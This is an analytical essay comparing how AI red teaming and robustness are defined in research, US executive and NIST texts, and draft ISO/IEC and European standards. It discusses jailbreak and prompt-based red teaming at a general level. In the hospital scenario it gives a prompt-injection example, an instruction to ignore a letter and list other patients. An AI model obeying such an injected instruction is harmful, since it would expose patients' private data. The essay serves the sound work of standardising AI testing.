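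The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some organisations ran a single round, while others ran several and used early results to decide where to look next. The attackers were hand-picked experts, crowds or language models. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. People with little time tended to try attacks that succeeded easily, so harder kinds could go untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none of the six came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, including some that more systematic tests had missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

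The 104 papers varied as much as the six exercises. In 42, researchers used AI to generate or judge large numbers of tests; in 20, people did this by hand; in 14, a program kept altering a prompt until the model failed; and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as poor safeguards in less common languages. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. These counts probably overstate how much the term's meaning varied, because the group also searched for "jailbreak", the common term for getting past a model's safeguards, and included work on those attacks as similar in spirit. The six exercises are better evidence, though they are few and companies chose what to disclose about most of them.

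Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming was useful as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting it as an answer to every worry about AI came close to "security theater". They proposed a set of questions for each exercise to answer:

- **Before:** Which version of the model is under test, and with what safeguards? What threat and what specific vulnerability is the team looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team, who isn't, and why?
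- **During:** How much time, computing power and access do the testers have, and does this match what a real adversary would have? What instructions and tools do they get?
- **After:** Who sees the report, and what does it leave out? What did the exercise cost? Did it succeed by its own criteria? Who is responsible for fixing the problems, and how will anyone check the fix?

Answering these questions would reveal most of the differences between the six exercises but would not remove them, because the list sets no right answers. For example, it includes the question of what level of risk is acceptable but doesn't propose one. A committee that turned the questions into documentation requirements would get clearer reports, but a company could answer them all truthfully after only an afternoon of red teaming.

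### Three proposals for the term

In 2024 and 2025, researchers who agreed that the term was muddled disagreed about what it should cover. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses too much on models and too little on the systems and organisations around them. Under their proposal, testing a finished model would be a small part of a process that starts before anything is built, when a team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired.

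They present the proposal as a return to red teaming's original purpose as a critical thinking exercise. Their own history doesn't quite support this, since it begins with Prussian officers simulating an enemy. Red teaming as critical thinking also has a long record, as the Defense Science Board's examples show, but it was one kind among several. The proposal also creates a practical problem, because if red teaming includes challenging every major decision in a project, it is hard to say what part of risk management it leaves out, or how an outsider could tell whether a company had done it.

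Sinha and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2024 review, want to make AI red teaming a branch of the older practice of red teaming in computer security. This would give AI red teams rules of engagement, duties to report what they find and better tools. They argue that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only the model is not imitating an attacker. They cite a comparison of research on the two kinds of team, in which none of the 69 papers on security red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand or scanning the wider system. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, however, since companies that combine the two may not publish.

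Critics of such a merger think AI differs in kind from other software, and that security's structures would hamper a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities overlap even if the systems differ. Their case is good where there is an intruder, but weaker for a chatbot that gives a distressed teenager bad advice, where nobody has broken in and the person harmed is the user. They include such harms and recommend bringing in psychologists, but their definition centres on a realistic attacker, who has little part in these cases.

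In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that the people who do red teaming matter as much as the method. The four Microsoft researchers compare red teaming with content moderation on social media, where companies relied for years on hidden, often outsourced workers and on their own staff's gut feelings about what was harmful. Red teamers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker for hours at a time, and the researchers expect them to suffer some of the same psychological injuries as moderators. The essay presents no new data, and they acknowledge that little research exists on red teamers themselves. They also ask whose values decide what counts as harm, a question that Ganguli and colleagues left to their crowdworkers. A definition of red teaming that covers only the activity would leave out who judges harm and what protection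 they get.

### What most of the senses shared

Red teaming had no single research meaning for a committee to preserve. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, acknowledges that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation" and says its main aim is to cover all the ways a system could do harm. A security team that needs to find only one way into a system has almost the opposite aim.

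Most of the senses still shared some features. The testers tried to make something fail, whereas an ordinary test might check that it works, and finding a failure was always stronger evidence than not finding one. They had some freedom to choose their methods, and could usually change them as they learned. Their findings were meant for people who could change the thing being tested. Ganguli and colleagues even included "updating the model" in their description of red teaming, although Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

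Whether a standard changes the meaning of red teaming depends on which earlier sense it is compared with, because independence, a realistic adversary and an agreed measure of success were common in some senses and missing from others. A standard that limits red teaming to attacks on security drops most of what the 2022 studies did but leaves the security meaning largely unchanged. A standard that lets a company run only a fixed list of prompts gives up the tester's freedom to depart from a script, which nearly all the senses included. A standard that requires an independent team goes further than Perez and colleagues did, since they used the same model as attacker and target.

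## What red teaming means in government texts and draft standards

The US government defined AI red teaming in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order belongs with law rather than guidance because it binds federal agencies and can create duties for companies where a statute allows it. The order defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system (Federal Register, 2023). The rest of the definition describes usual practice. Testers often work with the developers in a controlled environment, and they are "most often" dedicated red teams that use adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

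The words "often" and "most often" make the adversary optional. An engineer who asks a chatbot polite, ordinary questions fits the definition if her testing is structured and meant to find flaws. A standards committee would probably have moved both phrases into notes, because they describe typical cases and don't distinguish red teaming from anything else. The remaining definition, structured testing to find flaws, would cover most software testing.

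The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, pointed out at the time that most security definitions of red teaming, including NIST's, centre on imitating an attacker, while the order's definition is not limited to security and doesn't necessarily require an attack.

The order's definition is broader than the research senses because it covers harmful answers, security holes and misuse together. However, the word "structured" narrows it slightly. In 2022, Anthropic's staff found a type of attack through informal testing that the company's large organised exercise had missed, and it isn't clear that their testing would count as red teaming under the order.

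### A second meaning inside the same order

Later sections of the order use the term more narrowly. They concern "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines to help developers run red-teaming tests, especially on these models. The Commerce Department had to require companies to report how such models performed in tests based on NIST's guidance.

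Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on a short list of dangers:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

Discriminatory output, which the definition names, is not on this list. The target also changes from an AI system to a model, which the order defines as a component of a larger system. The reports also had to cover measures taken to "improve performance on these red-team tests". Developers can show improvement only if they can compare a test's result with an earlier one. A team that describes one successful attack has found a flaw, as the definition requires, but has not measured the model's performance. The reporting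 duty is closer to what researchers call capability evaluation.

The order set no pass mark in either place and did not forbid the release of a model that did badly. Under the interim rule, a company that had not tested for these dangers had no results to report.

### How NIST repeated the definition

The order required NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", so the government expected others to adopt its wording. That wording began to change almost at once. Carnegie Mellon University (2024), reporting on an event held to support NIST's work, summarised the order's definition as structured testing "using adversarial methods". This summary dropped the order's qualifier "most often", which made adversarial methods part of the definition. The university also noted that the order did not specify what a red-teaming exercise involves.

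NIST's own documents mostly moved the other way, toward a broader definition. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published that July as a companion to the agency's voluntary risk framework, covers generative AI. Its definition of red teaming keeps the structured test, the controlled environment and the work with developers. It adds inaccurate outputs to the harmful and discriminatory ones, and it leaves out adversarial methods and misuse. Under this definition, checking whether a chatbot gets historical dates right could count as red teaming.

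A few paragraphs later, the companion describes red teaming again, as exercises to identify how a "model or system" might behave badly and to stress-test its safeguards. The first definition mentions only a system. The sentence containing the second description ends in a closing quotation mark with no opening one, so NIST probably adapted it from another text without fully merging it with the first definition.

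NIST placed red teaming under "structured public feedback", next to focus groups, surveys and field tests. This affects who can do it. The companion describes exercises by members of the public expected to use the system, specialists in a field such as medicine, a mixture of the two, and people working with a generative model. Members of the public do not need technical skills, and NIST thinks their exercises can work better in large groups. It recommends teams diverse in background and discipline, but does not require testers to be independent of the developer.

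NIST also advises organisations to follow the rules for human subjects research, including informed consent and payment, when they collect feedback in these ways. None of the security definitions treats the tester as someone who may need protection. NIST's advice partly addresses Gillespie and colleagues' worry about the psychological effects of this work, although its pages on red teaming do not discuss those effects.

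The shortest version is in NIST's online glossary of security terms. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* consists only of the first sentence of the order's definition, which describes a structured effort to find flaws, often with the developers' help. The glossary credits that sentence to Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, another NIST publication of July 2024 that the order had called for. The entry leaves out the definition's second sentence, which mentions an adversary. It also doesn't mention harmful outputs or a red team.

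President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order's duties ended, but NIST's publications stayed in place. In March 2025, NIST (2025) defined red teaming in the glossary of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and cited the revoked order as the source. The online glossary entry was still there in March 2026.

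The 2025 version again defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws and vulnerabilities. NIST kept unforeseen or undesirable behaviour and the risks of misuse as examples. It dropped the references to harmful or discriminatory outputs, limitations, a controlled environment and work with developers.

The word "discriminatory" may have been cut to shorten the entry for security readers rather than because of the change of government. The publication is about attacks on AI systems, and the entry also drops other phrases that have no political meaning. The definition hardly changes, because the examples follow the word "including" and a discriminatory answer is still an undesirable behaviour. However, a company that used the examples as a checklist would no longer find discrimination on it.

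NIST began work on the practical guidance that the order called for. On 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days allowed, it released a first public draft on managing the misuse of dual-use models, according to NIST's summary of its work under the order. That draft and the definitions are government guidance.

### ISO/IEC 42119-7

SC 42 registered its own project on red teaming on 15 April 2025, three months after the order's repeal. The project's scope, as published by ISS, is for "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming all types of AI systems, not just the chatbots in most of the research. A bank's credit-scoring system would be in scope, for example, and a red team might test which false statements on an application form get a loan approved.

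The scope also lists "attack vectors", the routes by which an attack can reach a system, among the things a team has to identify. The committee's idea of red teaming therefore seems to include some kind of adversary, unlike NIST's shortest version. But the scope does not specify who that adversary is or whether the testers must be independent.

The committee describes the content as guidance, with recommendations for fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The scope does not mention requirements, but a technical specification can contain them, and this one may still do so. If the final text contained only guidance, a company could not fail to conform to it.

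The document's editor comes from South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which also proposed the project. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* describes red teaming as a way to explore a system's safety aggressively. Its two examples of what red teaming could find are a generative model that provides incorrect information and one that people exploit by getting round its protections. Only the second needs an attacker. ETRI is aiming for procedures that hospitals, banks and defence organisations could all use.

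According to ETRI, the committee plans to align red teaming, "as appropriate", with ISO/IEC 29119, the software testing series that ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 already applies to AI. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, one part of the series, divides testing into named processes. The table below illustrates how a red team's work could fit these processes and does not reproduce the committee's draft.

| Test process | What a red team could do |
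|---|---|
| Test strategy and planning | Choose the system, the harms to look for and the attackers to imitate; agree on time, budget and limits |
| Test design and implementation | Write the first attacks and decide what would count as success |
| Test environment and data management | Set up accounts, a copy of the system and invented personal records |
| Test execution | Run the attacks and keep the replies |
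| Test incident reporting | Describe each success so that someone else can repeat it |
| Test monitoring and control | Move time to the attacks that look promising; decide when to stop |
| Test completion | Write the final report and store the attacks for later use |

A careful red team already does most of this, and some of it would improve current practice, since a test plan normally includes a rule for when to stop. The relation between design and execution is more awkward. In conventional testing, each test case has an expected result, which the tester compares with what happened. But a red teamer often can't design the next attack until the last one has failed, and may not recognise the failure she is looking for until she sees it.

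The test processes can be repeated, so a team could treat each new idea as another short round of design and execution. This could preserve the tester's freedom, but if every change of direction needed a new approved test case, testers would probably change direction less often. The phrase "as appropriate" allows the committee to avoid requiring that approval.

The scope leaves open whether red teaming ends with finding flaws or also includes measuring them, because the "findings" it covers could be a list of successful attacks or a success rate. Suppose a team finds three ways to make a chatbot reveal a customer's address. The developer can fix all three without knowing how often each one works. A buyer choosing between two chatbots needs the rates, so the testers must use the same attacks on both and judge success in the same way. Judging consistently is hard, as Wan and colleagues found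 when eight automated judges gave conflicting verdicts on the same replies. Using the same attacks also pulls red teaming towards a fixed list of prompts.

The boundary between a model and a system causes similar trouble. The scope refers only to systems, but a team can get different results depending on whether it tests the model or the whole system. A model might explain how to make a poison while the finished product, which filters its replies, does not. Another model might be harmless by itself but leak messages once a company connects it to company email. A specification could require tests of the whole system, which would catch the second problem but reveal little about what happens if someone removes the filter. The US order had the same ambiguity, because its definition referred to systems while its reporting duty referred to models.

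### Singapore's ISO/IEC 42119-8

The public text of the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 is fuller and more specific. As BSI reproduces it, the proposal describes red teaming as an "adversarial and dynamic process" that relies on the ingenuity of people or models to probe a system with prompts and find vulnerabilities, biases and potential for misuse. This is close to what researchers did in 2022, in that the attacker can be a person or a model and the work changes as it goes along. The proposal contrasts red teaming with benchmarking and treats the two as complementary.

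The proposal then limits the document's scope to "AI safety red teaming" with prompt-based attacks, on systems that take in text and produce text. It leaves out data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model inversion (using a model's outputs to reconstruct information about that data). Singapore justifies this scope by saying that governments and companies mainly red team with prompts today. The best-known exercises support this, since the two 2022 studies and the DEF CON event all relied on prompts. Researchers who want AI red teaming to be part of security would object that attackers do not limit themselves in this way.

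Strictly, this limits what the document covers without changing what red teaming means, and SC 42 could still define the term more broadly in 42119-7. But a hospital that asks a supplier for red teaming "according to ISO/IEC 42119-8" would get tests with prompts, and might not realise that nobody had checked the training data. The two documents may also end up with different boundaries. ISO's abstract for 42119-8 lists 42119-7 among the "existing standards" it builds on, although SC 42 has not finished either document.

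Whether a test is in scope depends on the method of attack rather than the harm. The proposal names disclosure of sensitive data as a risk that generative AI makes worse. A test is in scope if the tester gets a chatbot to recite someone's medical history by asking clever questions, but probably not if she infers the same history through a statistical attack on the model's outputs.

The proposal treats safety as part of quality. It is a "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)" and refers to other ISO/IEC standards that list the quality characteristics of AI systems. This is practical because software testers already know how to plan and report on quality, but it also puts a dangerous answer in the same category as a clumsy summary. Quality usually means how well a product meets people's needs, and a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent meets the needs of the person who asked.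 The assessment therefore works for safety only if it also counts the needs of everyone else.

The proposal is also for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification", which would explain what an assessment should cover but, with good reason, leave out technical details such as a minimum number of prompts. A suitable number depends on the system and on how bad a failure would be, and any fixed figure could soon be out of date or become the most that anyone does.

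However, Singapore also wants reproducible, comparable results, an aim that Enterprise Singapore repeated when it announced the project. If a chatbot reveals private data in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% with 10 prompts and more than 99% with 500. Two companies could use these different numbers of prompts and both report no leaks, but the 10-prompt result would mean almost nothing. Requiring companies to state the number of prompts would solve much of this problem without setting a minimum, and the proposal does not rule out such a requirement.

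Singapore's project builds on its national tools for testing AI, including a starter kit for applications based on language models and a programme in which companies try out ways of having their systems tested. The proposal also cites joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025. Government guidance and national practice are therefore contributing to a consensus standard, much as the US order intended for NIST's work.

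### Europe's security drafts and the Japanese guide

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers much of what Singapore leaves out. The public can see its contents page but not its testing clauses. The headings list "composite and red-team testing" as one kind of security test among several, separate from adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, tests for resistance to poisoning, and tests of whether someone can exploit the model or algorithm.

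In research, adversarial testing usually either includes red teaming or means the same thing, but the European headings suggest a different division. Adversarial testing has subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows, such as whether they can see inside the model or only read its replies. These subclauses seem to describe a planned test of known attacks. "Composite" presumably means combining several attacks, as a real intruder would, which would bring red-team testing close to its older meaning in computer security.

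The red-teaming clause must be short, because it begins on the same page as the clauses on exploitation testing, acceptance criteria and documentation. By contrast, the draft's measures against confidentiality attacks run to about three pages. A clause of a few lines can require a red-team test, but it has little room to explain how to do one well.

The clause on acceptance criteria is the only sign in these documents of a threshold for testing. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure works. The clause's heading leaves open whether the committee will set the criteria itself or tell each provider to choose and record its own. A single numerical threshold seems unlikely, since the draft covers high-risk systems ranging from recruitment software to medical devices.

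ETSI's EN 304 223 is also a security document. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, so it starts from protecting the system rather than from the harm an answer might do to its reader.

Singapore's proposal cites the government guide by Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, as an example of current practice. The guide covers the people involved in more detail than the standards' scopes do. Its roles include an "attack planner/conductor" and an expert on the AI system, and it has sections on the manager responsible for developing and providing the target system and on other stakeholders. The staffing therefore includes an attacker, which NIST's definitions do not require. The guide covers red teaming before and after release, whereas NIST's 2024 companion mentions both but concentrates on the period before.

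### The definitions side by side

Some of the questions that Feffer and colleagues proposed for red-teaming exercises can also be asked of the official texts, although a scope or contents page can show only part of what a final standard will require.

| Text | Target | Adversary | Failures covered | Who may do it | What someone must produce | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (law, revoked) | AI system; for reports, certain large models | Usual but optional | Almost any flaw; for interim reports, a few dangerous abilities | Usually a dedicated team, often with developers | Reports to the government on certain large models | None |
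| NIST companion for generative AI, 2024 (guidance) | System, or "model or system" | Not mentioned in the definition | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, and other flaws | The public, experts, or people with a generative model | Nothing compulsory | None |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks, 2025 (guidance) | AI system | Usual but optional | Flaws, including undesirable behaviour and misuse | Anyone | Nothing compulsory | None |
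| ISO/IEC 42119-7 (consensus standard, in draft) | Any AI system | Implied by "attack vectors" | Open | Open | Documented findings | None in the scope |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (consensus standard, in draft) | Text-to-text generative systems | Yes, using prompts | Vulnerabilities, biases and misuse | People or models | Documentation and an interpretation of results | No minimum number of prompts |
| prEN 18282 (consensus standard, in draft) | High-risk AI systems | Yes, a malicious third party | Breaches of security | Open | Documentation of testing | A clause on acceptance criteria |

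The texts in the table differ most in which failures they cover. The US texts cover nearly everything that can go wrong, while the European draft covers only security. The consensus standards call for more documentation than NIST does. None of the public texts requires testers from outside the company, although twenty years earlier the Defense Science Board considered independence essential to a red team.

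### A leak with no attacker

The differences matter most when a system fails without anybody attacking it. Suppose a hospital is testing a language model that summarises doctors' letters. A tester asks for a summary of one patient's letter, as any doctor would, and the summary includes another patient's diagnosis. The leak is serious, but it is not obvious that finding it counts as red teaming, because the tester wasn't trying to trick the model.

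Under the executive order, she was red teaming, provided that the summary was part of a structured test. She was looking for flaws and found an undesirable behaviour, and the order did not require adversarial methods. The same is true under NIST's 2025 definition and the one-sentence glossary entry, for the same reason.

The 2024 companion also counts her work as red teaming, since a leak of health information is a harmful output and she needs no special skills to take part. But it has a separate category for field testing, which simulates the conditions in which people will use a system. Her work fits that category at least as well, so the hospital could reasonably record it as either.

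It is not yet clear whether ISO/IEC 42119-7 will require red teaming to involve an adversary. The reference to attack vectors suggests that a red team needs an attack, but the example of incorrect information in ETRI's account does not involve one. The requirement will depend on whether the committee makes the adversary an essential characteristic in its definition or only mentions it in a note.

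Her work probably doesn't count as red teaming under Singapore's proposal, because she made no attack. The proposal would still cover what she found, since it lists disclosure of sensitive data as a risk, and a benchmark or another quality test could include an ordinary summary. Leaving her work out of red teaming would therefore matter little if the hospital follows the whole document, but more if a contract requires only the red teaming part.

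The European draft most clearly excludes the doctor. It defines an attack as an attempt to do something harmful or unauthorised to an asset, and she only asked for a summary of her own patient's letter. A "confidentiality attack" is a kind of attack, so that term doesn't apply either. The definition of "model flaw" covers a weakness "that is exploited to compromise" the system, and nobody exploited this one, although a note states that flaws exist independently of external attacks. If she had instead typed an instruction to ignore the letter and list other patients, the draft would have classed the same leak as the result of a prompt injection, and finding it as security testing.

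The European draft defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality of the system or its assets, and the definition doesn't mention an attacker. If the model revealed the diagnosis to the wrong doctor after release, the hospital would therefore have a cybersecurity incident, even though using ordinary requests to look for the same leak before release would not have been a red-team test.

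## What robustness means in research and in standards

Red teaming had no single research meaning for a committee to change. But researchers who study deliberate attacks on AI models define robustness with a formula, so a reader can check which parts of the formula a standard keeps.

### The research formula

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example by labelling a photograph "car" or "lorry". Its adversarial robustness is how well it performs when an attacker picks the most damaging change to each input from a stated set of changes. Researchers usually measure this with the worst-case loss:

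> R(f) = E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], taking the maximum over all δ in Δ

- *x* is an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label.
- *f* is the classifier, so *f(x)* is the label it gives to the photograph.
- *δ* is a change to the input, such as making a few pixels slightly brighter.
- *Δ* is the set of changes the attacker may choose from, for example every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.
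- *L* is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.
- *max* picks out the largest loss that any change in Δ can cause for that photograph.
- *E* is the average over photographs of the kind the classifier is meant to handle.

With this loss, R(f) is the share of photographs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label. If R(f) is 0.6, the classifier's worst-case accuracy is 40%.

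The maximum is hard to calculate. Even a colour image of ten by ten pixels can have about 10³⁶⁹ versions within the limit of 8, so attack programs search for a damaging change without trying every version. They can miss some damaging changes, and the accuracy they report may then be too high. Formal verification proves, for particular photographs, that no change in Δ alters the label. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats attacks as giving an upper bound on adversarial robustness and proofs as giving a lower bound. If attacks bring accuracy down to 40% and proofs cover 25% of the photographs, the true figure is between 25% and 40%.

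Robustness to natural corruption concerns damage that nobody chose, such as blur, rain, a change in brightness or a distorted signal. The tester takes an average over a list of such corruptions instead of the maximum, which can give a very different result. Suppose a classifier labels every photograph correctly under nine of ten changes and wrongly under the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% if the changes are equally likely, but 0% if an attacker always picks the tenth.

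Robustness to distribution shift concerns a change in the whole population of inputs rather than damage to each one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that the new images differ from those in the training data. A system can also cause the shift itself, as when a film recommender changes the user tastes it then has to predict.

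Each kind of robustness is relative to something the researcher has to name, whether that is the set Δ, a list of corruptions or a new population. A result for one kind is weak evidence about the others. The boundaries between corruption, distribution shift and "natural" robustness vary from paper to paper, and some computer vision work has used "robustness" to mean plain accuracy on held-out test images.

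### The definition in ISO/IEC 22989

SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance ...". Using performance instead of loss makes little difference. But the definition has no equivalent of Δ, the set of changes the system must withstand, and "any circumstances" appears to include every possible change.

No system meets this definition if it is read literally. If someone leaves the lens cap on, every photograph is black and no classifier can keep labelling 95% of them correctly. The lens cap would not affect a program that always answers "car", but the program's accuracy would fall on any road with more lorries. A tester also could not confirm that a system met the definition. BSI states on its project page for a related standard that testing every input would be ideal but "is not tractable", because there are too many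 inputs or because nobody can say where they end.

The committee may have meant "any" as "whatever circumstances the user has in mind". Robustness would then be a relation between a system and a set of conditions, as in research, but with the conditions unspecified. A definition for all AI systems could hardly specify them, since blur is irrelevant to a program that scores loan applications, and a list of examples would exclude whatever it omitted. But the wording doesn't convey this narrower meaning. If the definition were substituted for "robust" in a contract requiring that "the system shall be robust", the supplier would have to maintain performance in fog, floods and power cuts.

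### How other standards put the conditions back

Other ISO/IEC texts keep the phrase but narrow the circumstances. ISO/IEC 25059, which lists the quality characteristics of AI systems, changes "ability" to "degree" in the definition, so that robustness is the degree to which a system can maintain its performance. Wang and colleagues read this as an emphasis on measurement. The change also removes most of the problem with reading the definition literally, since a system can have a low degree of robustness without failing the definition. The circumstances the standard names include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, so robustness covers both attacks and accidents.

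The two standards also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. Robustness is one part of reliability in ISO/IEC 25059, as ISO/IEC (2023) confirms in a later standard. Wang and colleagues found that the draft of ISO/IEC 22989 instead makes reliability part of robustness. A buyer who asks for a "reliable" system could therefore be asking for robustness along with other qualities, or for only part of robustness.

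The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It sorts these methods into statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops compared with undisturbed data; formal methods, which prove properties mathematically; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement. The report repeats the phrase "under any circumstances", but according to Wang and colleagues it mainly discusses changes in input data. CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted Part 1 unchanged as a European technical report.

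Part 2 covers formal methods and comes much closer to research. The enquiry draft from ISO/IEC (2022) calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates, and defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes such as the size of a face in a picture. It then gives two ways to express stability, which means that the output stays the same as the input varies. A tester can check whether the output's variation stays under a threshold, which corresponds to fixing Δ in the formula, or measure how large the stable domain is, which corresponds to finding the largest Δ that keeps the output stable. The result is a proof, a counterexample or inconclusive.

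The same draft separates local from global robustness. A local property concerns one input, such as a photograph of a car that should still be classified as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. A proof of this property does not cover other photographs. A global property holds for every possible input. Global robustness is a more realistic goal for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where engineers can state the valid range of each input, than for a system that handles photographs.

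Government guidance gives this distinction more weight than the standard does. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, says in a non-binding guide that providers of high-risk systems must verify both local and global robustness. But in the guide's example of an employee promotion system, the provider finds no suitable formal method and relies on statistics and experiments, which can reveal failures but cannot guarantee how the system will behave on all possible inputs.

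### The draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, on statistical methods, shows in more detail how a committee narrows "any circumstances" to something a tester can measure. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated this enquiry draft in December 2025. Its clause on robustness properties opens with the familiar definition, then calls it a "general goal" and divides it into two parts.

In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended domain. For a system that transcribes German as people speak it in Germany, the draft's examples include background speech, a poor microphone and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside that domain, such as a caller who speaks Austrian German. It also covers changes in the mix of familiar inputs. Suppose the system gets 90% of words right for men and 96% for women, and its makers expected equal numbers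 of each. If 80% of callers are men, the overall score falls from 93% to 91.2%, even though accuracy for each group is unchanged.

The organisation defines and documents the boundary of the system's domain. Errors with Austrian callers are out-of-domain if it writes "German as spoken in Germany", but in-domain if it writes "German". In the first case, the draft notes that testing the system on Austrian German does not mean it is designed for it. The draft requires the organisation to state which kind of robustness it is assessing, but not to assess both.

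Adversarial robustness fits this division badly. The draft places it under in-domain robustness and describes adversarial examples as inputs with slight perturbations designed to cause an incorrect response. But the draft also gives adversarial testing as an example of measuring a drop in performance, and the rule for judging such drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data. An adversarial photograph therefore seems to be inside the domain in one clause and outside it in another. Researchers avoid this difficulty by stating Δ directly, so they do not need to decide whether the altered photograph still belongs to the domain.

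#### Stability as a separate term

The only term that the draft defines for itself is "stability", the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Unlike the definition of robustness, this one requires the changes to be specified. But it does not require the output to be correct. The research formula compares the output with the correct label *y*, whereas stability compares it with the output before the change. A classifier that labels everything "car" is therefore perfectly stable, even though most of its labels are wrong, and one that mislabels a lorry in sunshine is stable if it makes the same mistake in the rain.

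The definition of stability has also changed within the series. The 2022 draft of Part 2 defined it as the "extent" to which a neural network's output stays the same. The 2025 draft defines it as an "ability" of an AI system, the reverse of the change ISO/IEC 25059 made to robustness. AESIA's guide defines it in a third way, as the degree to which an output may change in a controlled manner. A company that reports "98% stability" would need to say which definition it is using.

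#### Who sets the threshold

Before the assessment, an organisation that follows the draft has to set a threshold for each robustness property, based on the task, the context and existing good practice, and justify it in the documentation. The system "shall be considered robust along that property" if its drop in performance is lower than the threshold. Similar rules apply to the share of failed test cases and to the estimated probability of a failure. Two further methods estimate how far an input is from the point where the decision changes and how complicated the network's outputs are. For these, the draft recommends only comparing one model with another.

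The draft gives no values and no upper limit on the drop. An organisation that doesn't set a threshold at the outset can set one during development, after measuring a baseline, when it will have a fair idea of what its system can pass. The duty to justify the number is the main protection against a convenient choice, and how well it works will depend on who reads the justification.

Neither the research formula nor the draft sets a pass mark. Researchers report a figure for a stated Δ and leave readers to compare models. The draft requires a pass mark to be chosen, but the resulting pass or fail verdict can hide the figure. A system described as "robust to blur" could have lost one point of accuracy or, with a generous threshold, twenty.

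#### The clause on adversarial robustness

The draft's last clause covers measuring adversarial robustness in two sentences. A tester "can" calculate how often the system misclassifies inputs when perturbations are limited to a fixed maximum, and "can" use certain methods to create the perturbations. The fixed maximum corresponds to Δ, so the research meaning is recognisable. But the clause contains no "shall" and doesn't specify a perturbation size or a minimum attack strength.

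A weak attack makes a system look more robust than a strong one would. The first method in the clause, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step in the direction that should increase the loss most. Projected Gradient Descent, also in the clause, repeats smaller steps and usually finds more failures. A company could use either and report the result as adversarial robustness. The clause also lists techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a network's internal workings and not a standard way of attacking one.

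DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification published five years before the international draft (DIN, 2020), covers the subject at much greater length. Its requirements specific to adversarial robustness run to about twelve pages, with subclauses on analysing threats, estimating likelihood and impact, evaluating robustness and reducing the risk. It has a parallel set of requirements for corruption robustness.

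#### Where the draft goes further than research, and where it is looser

The draft is stricter about ordinary disturbances than much research is. Testers have to examine meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately where they can. Researchers typically test a model once for a paper, but the draft requires the organisation to collect representative data regularly after release and apply the same thresholds to it, at a frequency that depends on the risk. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must test it on both the old and the new data.

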